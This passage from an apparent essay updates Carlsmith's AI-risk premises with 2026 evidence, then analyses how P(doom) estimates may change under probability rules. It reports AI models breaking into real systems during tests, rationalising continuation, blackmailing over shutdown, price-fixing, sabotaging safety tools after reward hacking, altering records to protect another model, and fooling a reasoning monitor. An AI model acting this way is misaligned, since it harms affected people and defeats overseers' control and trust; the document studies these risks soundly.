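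Even if all of Thorstad's objections succeed, they do not justify a figure as low as 0.1%. Thorstad concluded that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that governments' concern about AI should rest on a correspondingly strong argument. But an unproven claim can still be fairly likely. Someone convinced by his paper might cut Alignment difficulty from 40% to 10%, which would lower Carlsmith's original total to about 1.3%. To go down to 0.1%, they would need positive evidence strong enough to make them 99.9% sure that alignment is easy.

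## What language models have shown about each premise

By December 2026, AI companies had built systems that fit much of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, and some of those systems had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. This is evidence for higher probabilities on Timelines and Incentives, and a moderately higher one on Alignment difficulty. It is much weaker evidence about High-impact failures and Disempowerment, because nobody has reported an AI system doing damage anywhere near $1 trillion or withstanding a determined attempt to shut it down. The Catastrophe premise is mostly a question about values, which the behaviour of language models can hardly settle.

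Hadshar (2023), *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, provides a baseline. She drew on published research, a database of examples and interviews with six researchers who worked on the risk, but interviewed no sceptics. She found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its objective in a way its designers did not want. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game, and it learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points. Hadshar found fewer examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later, and these examples were open to interpretation. She knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power in a misaligned way.

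That absence might have meant that existing systems were too weak or not goal-directed enough to seek power, or that the danger was not real. Several of the researchers Hadshar interviewed cared little about the experiments, and one put roughly 60% of the weight on theoretical arguments. The systems of 2026 are far more capable and can pursue a goal for many hours, so their behaviour is better evidence than any Hadshar had.

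### Timelines

An APS system needs advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. In 2021, Carlsmith thought every existing system lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both.

AI research and development is one field that could supply the advanced capability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tracked the models' skill at it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that this skill was rising fast in publicly available models and becoming harder to measure. This is partly because models now score near the top of the tests. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models had done so on the best tests the company used to judge whether they could automate research.

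In May, METR (2026) considered Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, incapable of research and development in key fields. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The threshold is meant to come before the dangerous ability, so crossing it does not prove that a model outperforms the best researchers. But a system can meet Carlsmith's condition in just one field that confers power, and it is hard to maintain that none will do so in the next four decades.

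The evidence for agentic planning is stronger. In 2026 Anthropic examined seven test runs in which its models had gained access to outside systems without permission. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person directed the individual steps. When Claude Mythos 5 lacked something it needed, it tried to pay for it, failed, and then found a free substitute. By the standard people apply to one another, this is planning in Carlsmith's sense.

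Tests in 2025 gave signs of strategic awareness. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where it read emails suggesting that it would soon be shut down. In one run it also found evidence of an executive's affair and threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested, and similar behaviour in other companies' models. To make such a threat, a system has to represent, at least roughly, what a shutdown would prevent and how it could use a secret to pressure someone.

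Other evidence shows that this awareness is unreliable. In one of the incidents Anthropic studied, an internal research model tested whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet, a belief that would lead it to badly misjudge the effects of its actions. Such errors may not come from a lack of ability. When Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its own incident, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been while working on its task.

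Together these findings make 65% look too low for Timelines. With more than 40 years left before 2070, about 95% seems reasonable, which leaves about 5% for a war, a lasting ban, or an unexpected barrier to making such systems reliable. That change would raise Carlsmith's 2021 total from 5.1% to 7.5%. If Timelines were certain, the total would be 7.9%.

Carlsmith noted in 2021 that the date when APS systems arrive also affects how much can be learned about the risk from present-day systems. Multiplying the premises' probabilities leaves this effect out. The faults of today's language models matter a good deal for the later premises if APS systems are the next few generations of the same models, but they would be poor evidence about APS systems that arrived in 2065 and worked in an entirely different way.

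### Incentives

Carlsmith saw a 20% chance that the Incentives premise was false, because collections of specialised tools might do the work instead of general agents. Total spending on AI cannot settle this premise, since that money might have gone to tools. The relevant evidence is which kind of system companies chose to build and use.

AI companies have chosen to build agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. All four companies used these agents widely enough to make the assessment worthwhile. The same general models also write software, browse websites and take cybersecurity tests, whereas a tool-based approach would have used a separate program for each task.

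The sums involved suggest that the companies expect agents to become more important. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced a list of complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's position on AI regulation. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude now "leading" 26% of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that these were ordinary business. His reply also bears on Carlsmith's premise, because it suggests that handing a quarter of such work to an AI system had become an unremarkable commercial decision.

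Amodei also argued that a company worried about AI risk should build the most capable systems, because a careful developer can raise standards across the industry and its example has far more influence if it is at the frontier. Under this strategy, concern about the danger can itself become a reason to build APS systems, whereas Carlsmith had mostly discussed incentives that come from the systems' usefulness.

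Some doubt remains about strategic awareness, because fewer customers want it for its own sake. A company might prefer an agent that can fix software but doesn't know what would happen if someone turned it off. But developers train the same model on a wide range of text and then give it many kinds of work, and nobody has shown how to leave out that understanding without making the model much less useful.

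For Incentives, about 95% fits this record better than Carlsmith's 80%. With Timelines also at 95%, his total would be 8.9%, and certainty about both premises would raise it only to 9.9%. Reviewers who had doubted Incentives more would have to make larger changes. Nanda gave it 50%, so certainty about this premise alone would double his total from 9% to 18%. Thorstad gave it 20%, so certainty would multiply his total by five, but the result would still be about one in a million.

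### Alignment difficulty

Language models understand ordinary requests well. Someone who asks a model to book the cheapest possible flight does not need to tell it not to steal a ticket. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this was important evidence about alignment. Writers such as Yudkowsky and Soares had stressed that human values would be hard to specify, because any simple formula leaves out something people care about. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as most people could. He concluded that developers could consult a model instead of writing a formula, and that this part of the problem had turned out easier than those writers had suggested.

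Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that they had always expected an intelligent system to understand what people want, but doubted that developers could make it care. Barnett accepted that understanding does not guarantee good motives, but thought it still mattered that people could now access and use a model's judgements.

The two sides were partly arguing about who had predicted what, which matters little for Carlsmith's estimate. His 40% rested on developers' lack of direct control over a system's objectives, so evidence about whether models understand human values affects it indirectly. If they do, developers can use one model to judge another's behaviour and check far more of it than people could read. This helps only if a model's understanding influences what it does and the judging model is hard to fool.

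Evidence from 2026 was discouraging on both premises. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to take part in price-fixing in a business test, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. This is close to the case Yudkowsky and Bensinger had in mind, because the model broke a rule it had itself stated when it had a goal to reach. It is also a better test than Thorstad's question to GPT-4o about curing cancer, because it compares what a model said with what it did.

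Anthropic also tried a new AI monitor on the records of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor read the model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the incident, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this as true. The same monitor caught the other incidents, and a different set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in the Mythos 5 incident. Using models as judges therefore helps, but a judge can accept the mistakes in the reasoning it reads.

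#### What the experiments found

The incidents began in cybersecurity exercises, built by an outside partner, in which Anthropic's models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then reached a real security company's database.

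In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had said they were in a simulation, but by September it had withdrawn that explanation. Researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task.

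Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that it did not have permission. The internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, with a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. The 30% could therefore include both harmless behaviour by models that had recognised a test and the same self-serving reasoning that Mythos 5 had shown on the real internet.

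An earlier experiment, described in a November 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, examined how such habits could begin. The researchers trained a model on real coding tasks of the kind used to develop Claude, in conditions where it learned to cheat. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reported that the model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do these things. Specification gaming was already the best-supported danger in Hadshar's review, but most of the clear examples came from toy settings such as the boat race, and she could not tell whether the problem would ever become extreme. The 2025 result suggests one way it might, since the model that learned to cheat on its tasks also became less trustworthy in other respects. The researchers created these conditions to study the effect,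 so the experiment does not establish how often it happens in ordinary training.

Developers have also had success in removing bad behaviour. Anthropic traced the 2025 blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and concerned with its own survival, and says its newer models no longer behave this way (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Its researchers have since found other problems in new tests. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models altering records, hiding a change to software code and mislabelling a transcript, in some cases to protect another model or influence an evaluation. Fixing the behaviour that one test measures is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it first appears.

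#### Which way the figure should move

The premise depends partly on whether misaligned systems still look attractive to deploy. Anthropic found Mythos 5 attractive enough to deploy, and the company's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its researchers looked for a root cause in the model's training and found none.

The incidents also fit the premise's idea of power-seeking only loosely. Access to other people's computers and accounts is a form of power, but the models sought it to finish the exercise they had been given. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task, cooperation between models or attempts to escape oversight. Carlsmith's argument allows for this kind of power-seeking, because instrumental convergence is about power as a means to other goals. But a model whose only goal is to finish an exercise will stop when the exercise is finished, which makes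 it less dangerous than one with lasting goals.

A few months of changes to training seem to have cut the rate of harmful action in the replication by more than half. In a separate test, adding more training environments designed for alignment reduced the biased reasoning. If developers keep making progress at that rate as systems become more capable, practical alignment may be achievable. But Hadshar cited earlier experiments in which agents with badly specified objectives departed further from the intended goal as they became more capable, sometimes quite suddenly.

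A moderate increase, from 40% to between 50% and 60%, seems fair. The main reason is that developers failed to notice serious misalignment in a model they had tested and released. Carlsmith had treated this as a possible but fairly specific scenario when he discussed deliberate deception, yet it happened without the model planning to deceive its testers. Anyone defending a figure as high as Soares's 90% has to explain why ordinary training removed so much of the bad behaviour it targeted. Thorstad's 0.1% is much harder to defend, since he expected errors to become rarer as systems understood people better, and some of the worst errors so far came from one of the most capable models.

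If Carlsmith raised Timelines and Incentives to 95% each, put Alignment difficulty at 50% to 60%, and kept his 2021 figures for the other premises, his total would be between 11% and 13%. The superforecasters already put Alignment difficulty at 58% in May 2023. Raising their figures for Timelines and Incentives to 95% would increase the product of their medians only from 0.21% to 0.26%, so most of the disagreement is still about the later premises.

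### High-impact failures

Carlsmith set the threshold for this premise at $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. AI systems have now caused unintended harm in the real world, but on a far smaller scale.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September.

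In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, buying things or entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A careless model with vague instructions could do this without seeking power.

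Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. This is closer to what the premise describes, and it also happened outside Anthropic's own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran Mythos 5 through a cybersecurity exercise 43 times with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had disabled the safeguards that protect Anthropic's generally available models, so this rate of about one in five does not show how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use.

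Nobody has estimated the total cost of these events. Even at $10 million each, which is probably far too high for most of them, it would take 100,000 to reach the $1 trillion threshold. The premise covers the combined damage from all misaligned systems, so a very large number of small failures could qualify in principle. In practice, reaching the threshold would probably require systems with much more authority over money, infrastructure or weapons than these models had.

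The small scale of the harm so far is only weak evidence against the premise, because Carlsmith's 65% was for a world with APS systems, which would be more capable than current language models and much more widely used. Incidents with current models show something about how often misaligned behavior occurs, but little about how much harm it would do in those systems.

Carlsmith doubted this premise partly because he expected smaller accidents to come first and give people time to respond. With these incidents, that part of his forecast has come true. Soares had doubted that failures large enough to serve as a warning would come before a fatal one, but he was discussing disasters of around $1 trillion, so these incidents do not refute him. The anonymous engineer who gave this premise only 10% was relying on people to learn from small accidents, and some have now happened.

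This evidence gives little reason to change the figure, whether someone started at 65% or at the superforecasters' 25%. Anyone who feared there would be no warnings should be slightly reassured that the first have arrived. But these warnings also show that models will take harmful actions against real targets to finish a task, which should slightly worry anyone who thought misalignment would stay confined to laboratory demonstrations.

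### Disempowerment

No failure has cost more than $1 trillion, so the available evidence on whether people would regain control after one comes from how developers have detected and corrected much smaller failures.

Anthropic acted quite forcefully once it knew about the incidents. It searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. It gave METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

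Finding the problems took much longer. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August, after its first search missed a set of transcripts. Philadelphia police didn't learn of the July tip until the company told them in October. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that nobody there noticed at the time.

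The seven-month delay did little damage because the models did nothing to prolong it, such as hiding evidence, copying themselves elsewhere or interfering with the investigation. The disempowerment premise concerns systems that would resist correction, and successfully correcting models that do not resist is poor evidence about such systems. The correction does show that at least one company will accept some cost and embarrassment to fix a fault, which is necessary for containment but far from enough.

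#### METR's reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims come closest to an outside judgement of whether current models could escape control. Four of these reviews appeared in 2026.

| Month | Subject | METR's rating of the risk | Main reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible | Partly, weeks of use without a major incident |
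| May | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | The model could not do research in key fields |
| October | Misalignment in Anthropic's models of July 2026 | Low | The models' capabilities were limited |
| November | Automated research by Anthropic's models of July 2026 | Low | They had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

The conclusions are more reassuring than the reasons for them. In March, METR (2026) based its judgement partly on the absence of major incidents since Opus 4.6 came out. An early version of that model had carried out the January break-in, which nobody would discover for another five months. The break-in happened during a test and not in ordinary use, so it does not directly contradict METR's judgement. Still, it shows how easily incidents can seem absent because nobody has found them.

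Anthropic had based its low rating on a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR said it thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the rating because other evidence indicated that the model could not do the research in question.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dealt directly with misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

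Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a fuller argument for the same rating. Its main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the faults the company knows about. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. The company had nevertheless raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

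If the risk is low because the models are weak, the finding cannot support a low figure for Disempowerment, because that premise assumes systems strong enough to have already done more than $1 trillion of damage. A person could accept every one of METR's ratings and still give Disempowerment 80%. A finding of low risk that depends on weak models also becomes less reassuring as the models improve, as the change between METR's May and November reviews of automated research illustrates.

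METR studied whether AI agents inside four companies might start "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without their developer's knowledge or permission. The main finding, according to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), was that in early 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have made one very hard to shut down. The summary also reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. The main finding supports Aschenbrenner's view that people would have the upper hand at first. Carlsmith had accepted that they might, but doubted that it would last.

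The final question is whether developers would stop in time if correction became expensive. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company facing strong competitors may have good reasons to avoid such a promise, but the same competition would make it harder to stop in an emergency. Soares and Carlsmith argued about this pressure in 2021, and Anthropic's decision is slight evidence for Soares's view.

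The disagreement between Carlsmith (40%) and the superforecasters (5%) is therefore almost as unresolved as before. Better evidence would come from a capable system that actively resisted correction in a realistic setting, and from a record of how often its developers regained control. Tests of monitors against simulated sabotage are a start, but the people who design the sabotage may not anticipate what a more capable system would try.

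### Catastrophe

Whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what goals the AI systems actually have, so evidence about the goals that training produces has some bearing on the premise. Systems might use their power to end disease and poverty if they cared about people, but would leave a world of little value if they cared only about clicks. The price-fixing and the break-ins are slight evidence against Aschenbrenner's hope that AI systems would have better values than people, and the models' usually decent answers to moral questions are slight evidence for it.

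However, this evidence is very indirect. Misbehaviour on an assigned task, by a system that people can still correct, is a poor guide to how a system would govern the world if nobody could remove it. Any system in that position would also have taken power against people's wishes, so its values would probably differ from those of the well-behaved models of 2026.

People might disagree about the premise even if they knew exactly what the systems would do. Suppose AI systems took control and kept everyone healthy, safe and prosperous, but no human decision could ever again change the course of events. Someone who values welfare above all might consider this an excellent outcome and could give the premise 5%, while someone who thinks that humanity's potential includes governing itself would regard it as a permanent loss and could give the premise 95%.

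Carlsmith did not assume that humans should always keep power. He thought that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems might deserve moral concern, which could make it right to share some power with them. He worried about systems that escape people's control and then take power from them, so he could assign 95% to Catastrophe and still accept a future in which humans had chosen to give up some of their power.

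The superforecasters split widely on this premise in 2022, as one would expect if they were answering a question about values. A forecaster who already gives it Carlsmith's 95% has almost no room to raise their overall estimate by revising it, whatever AI systems do next. Moving from 40% to 95% would more than double the overall estimate, but that change would most likely come from thinking differently about what makes a future worth having.

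## Whether the changes fit the rules of probability

People who expect next year's AI systems to make them more worried have some reason to be more worried now. The exact rule, called conservation of expected evidence, is that a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. The rule is a test of whether a person's estimates are consistent with each other, not of whether 5% or 50% is the right estimate.

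### Predictable directions and unpredictable averages

Carlsmith imagined a person who is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart". This person puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% if the model is scary smart and 10% if it is not. Under the rule, their credence in catastrophe today has to be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

They will probably become more worried, and they know it. There is an 80% chance that the model will raise their estimate by eight points, to 50%, and a 20% chance that it will lower the estimate by 32 points, to 10%. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall are both worth 6.4 points, so they cancel. The entry on the rule at the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, gives the general form. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E that would support it:

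P(E) × [P(H given E) − P(H)] = P(not E) × [P(H) − P(H given not E)]

The advice in the same entry, that anyone who can anticipate a change in a particular direction should make it now, is mistaken if taken literally. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a person about to open a newspaper who is 99% sure that Trump has won an election. They are 99% sure that the newspaper will raise their credence to 100%, but they can't raise it to 100% beforehand, because there is a 1% chance that it will drop to zero.

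An estimate can rise steadily for years without breaking the rules of probability, and thinking otherwise is a similar mistake. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes a complaint that people whose worry about AI grows over the years should notice the trend and jump straight to where it leads. Suppose someone at 5% thinks that each year has a 5% chance of bringing a discovery that removes the danger, and expects to learn nothing else. Each year without the discovery raises their estimate by a fraction of a percentage point. After ten such years, which they thought 60% likely, they will be at 8.4%. Jumping to 8.4% at the start would have ignored the 40% chance of the discovery.

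### How much growth a person can expect

The rule also limits the chance that a credence will rise by a given factor. If a person's present credence is *p*, and *q* is the chance that it will grow to *x* times its size, then their average future credence is at least *q* × *x* × *p*, because a credence can't be negative. That average has to equal *p*, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*. A consistent person can give at most a 50% chance to their credence doubling and at most a 10% chance to it growing tenfold.

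This limit applies to growth at any time in the future, not just on a chosen date. If the person stopped revising as soon as the credence reached *x* times its starting value, the possible final credences would still have to average *p*, so the same limit follows.

Falls are much less restricted when the credence is small. Someone whose credence is 5% can be up to 97% sure that it will one day be 2.5%, because their confidence in safety would only have to rise from 95% to 97.5%. Carlsmith thought that people who consider a danger unlikely should usually expect to become less worried as they see more evidence. He wished that, when he gave his 5% estimate, he had thought harder about whether he expected this.

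### The river and the waterfall

Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, suggested to Carlsmith a case in which a person should expect to become more worried about something they think unlikely. Someone in a boat is 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles down the river. If there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8% now. If they pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, the chance of dying rises to 10%.

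They think this rise is 80% likely, but it is only two percentage points. The chance that a probability will grow to 1.25 times its current value can be at most 80%, so the example is exactly at the limit. A person who reaches the one-mile point, sees no sign and raises their estimate to 50% has either noticed something else or never really believed the 10%.

Several of the AI estimates work in the same way, because they depend on APS systems arriving. Their arrival would raise the superforecasters' total by a quarter and Carlsmith's 2021 total by about half. Wallace's would rise tenfold, which is consistent with the 10% chance he gave their arrival. Sceptics who had expected slow progress can therefore become much more worried without having made any mistake, but those who had expected fast progress would also need to learn something about the later premises.

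The river example assumes that nobody upstream can hear how big the waterfall is. If they could, anyone who expected a small waterfall would also expect to hear reassuring sounds. Experiments on current models give some early information of this kind about AI, so people who think alignment will be easy should expect many of those experiments to turn out well. Grace's other example, a long car trip, also includes the later decline. The chance of an accident today rises as the departure time approaches and the trip isn't cancelled, then falls during the drive as less of the journey remains.

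### Five changes compared with the limit

Liam Robins, a blogger in Washington, recently revised his estimate and published enough of his arithmetic to examine. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), he estimated the chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) gave that earlier estimate as 3.38% rather than 2.76%. The table compares his increase with three others and with a hypothetical move from Thorstad's figure to 1%.

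| Change | Growth | Highest chance a consistent person could have given it |
|---|---|---|
| Shah, 3% to 4% | 1.3 times | 75% |
| Carlsmith, 5% to 10% | 2 times | 50% |
| Superforecasters' median, 0.3% to 1% | 3.3 times | 30% |
| Robins, 3.38% to 17.42% | 5.2 times | 19% |
| Thorstad's figure to 1% (hypothetical) | 50,000 times | 0.002% |

None of the four actual changes is improbable enough to show that anyone reasoned badly. Even if Carlsmith's "above 10%" meant 20%, his limit would only fall to 25%. The superforecasters' row is only a loose guide, because the rule applies to one person's credence and their group gained members between the two rounds.

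### What could explain Carlsmith's doubling

The doubling from 5% to 10% might come from surprising evidence, from correcting inconsistent figures, or from noise in an imprecise number. The two figures alone are not enough to tell which.

If evidence caused Carlsmith's estimate to rise from 5% to 10% between April 2021 and March 2022, it had to be fairly strong. That rise multiplies the odds by about 2.1, so the evidence had to be about 2.1 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not. On his 2021 figures, even the arrival of APS systems would have multiplied the odds by only 1.6, because he also expected them in most of the worlds where things go well. No such system arrived in those eleven months. The reviews of his report are a better candidate, but Open Philanthropy had chosen some reviewers because it expected them to disagree, so the spread in the reviews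 should not have surprised him much.

Correction requires no new event. Someone whose figures conflict with the fear they expect to feel later, as Carlsmith's 8% did, can lose money on bets that look fair. Carlsmith imagined a person who puts catastrophe at 20% if the next model is scary smart, and who agrees to sell, in that event, a ticket paying $100 if catastrophe occurs. The price is $30, which seems generous for a ticket worth $20. Then the model appears, the person's estimate jumps to 50%, and they have to sell a $50 ticket for $30. (Nobody could collect on this bet after a real catastrophe, a problem he set aside.)

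The rule doesn't limit the size of such a correction. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* quotes Yudkowsky describing a similar experience. After learning more about a subject, he realised he could have predicted that almost any specific fact would move his opinion the same way. In a sense this violates the rule, because his earlier opinion had left out something he could already have known.

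The argument that the changes are noise starts from Carlsmith's admission that his estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood. Someone whose estimates follow the rules of probability, and who is now at 1%, should see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. If they do reach it, the chance of returning to 1% is at most 91%. Two complete swings from 1% to 10% and back should therefore be less than 1% likely, yet someone whose estimate follows their mood could go through them in a month. Estimates like these are rough measures of an opinion, so comparing any two of them with these limits would be pointless. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they are thinking about.

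Others doubt that the numbers mean much. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for policymakers, argues for the claim in its title. If a careful person can't distinguish 5% from 10%, a change from one to the other may not reflect a change in belief.

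But noise alone doesn't fit Carlsmith's case very well. Random variation should sometimes have brought his figure back to 5%, but each time he restated it over the following year, it was above 10%. A correction explains the change better than a surprise does, mainly because he identified a conflict between his beliefs and did not name an event that changed his mind. Noise probably affected how large the correction seemed.

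His later silence is also a little odd under probability theory. If a question will eventually be answered, the squares of all the changes in a consistent person's credence should add up, on average, to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is their starting credence. From 5%, that would take about 475 changes of one percentage point, or 19 changes of five points. Someone who follows the evidence closely should therefore change their estimate often, as the title of *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* suggests.

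How often an estimate should change depends on how the evidence arrives. A commenter on that post gave the example of a person who is at 50%, thinks doom could come at any time in the next ten years, and expects no warning. Their estimate falls by about a tenth of a point a week and jumps only if doom arrives. Carlsmith's estimate may have changed many times while staying "above 10%", or it may have changed only a few times because most of the informative evidence is still to come.

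### Separating evidence from method in Robins's figures

Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, listed 11 possible reasons to expect no catastrophe, including "AGI isn't coming soon" and "Unaligned ASI will spare us" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Robins gave probabilities for most of these claims and calculated the chance that none of them would prevent catastrophe. He put it at 30.63% in the 2025 post but later gave the figure as 37.5%.

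Robins thought this was too high and multiplied it by three discounts. He used 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed unworried too. Together they cut the estimate to 9% of its original size. One reader pointed out that the result could never exceed 9%, however likely Robins thought the 11 claims were. Robins called the discounts Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies odds, and applying the discounts to odds would not have capped the result.

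The figure calculated from the claims rose to 42.22% in 2026. Robins dropped two of the discounts and replaced the one for superforecasters with a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their median of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050 and 40% on his own figure.

| | Old discounts | New weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% from the claims | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 42.22% from the claims | 3.8% | 17.4% |

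Most of the increase came from the new method, as *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* acknowledges. His revised views on the claims would have raised the total by less than half a percentage point under the old method, while the new method would have raised it to 15.5% even if his views had not changed.

Some of the reasons for changing the method were themselves evidence. AI companies had begun to warn publicly about the danger, and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. So even here, learning something can't be sharply separated from correcting a mistake. But readers can see what Robins's estimate would have been without each change, which they can't do with Carlsmith's published figures. They can also see that he became more hopeful on one point, raising his estimate of the chance that people would identify and stop a misaligned system from 20% to 30%, because the first serious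 incidents had been small enough to respond to.

### From one in five million to 1%

Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is about one in five million. Anyone who holds it consistently must think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. Carlsmith imagined such a sceptic meeting an impressive new model and feeling that the risk might be 1% after all. If the model's ability caused the change, the sceptic should previously have given less than a 1 in 50,000 chance to a model being that capable. If they had given it more than a 50% chance, their estimate of the risk should still be below 0.00004% after seeing the model.

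Thorstad had given Timelines 75%, so he falls into the second group. The arrival of APS systems could raise his total by at most a third. A larger increase would have to come from the premises on which he was most confident, and his total is so low that it allows almost no chance that he misjudged them. If he thought there was a 1% chance that his critics were right, and that the risk was 5% if they were, his total would have to be at least 0.05%, which is 2,500 times his estimate.

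The limit also applies to less extreme views. Some people say they will take the risk seriously once a leading journal publishes the argument, and until then keep their estimate below one in a thousand. If they think publication is 10% likely and would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand. Carlsmith pointed out that, by the same reasoning, someone 99.99% sure of doom has to be about 99% sure that their estimate will never fall to 99%.

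Thorstad doubts that estimating AI risk is a sound method, and Carlsmith suspected that this doubt mattered more to their disagreement than the 0.00002% figure did. If so, the calculation is a fair criticism of treating that figure as a precise credence, but it does little to weaken Thorstad's reasons for thinking the risk is low.

### Admitting a mistake

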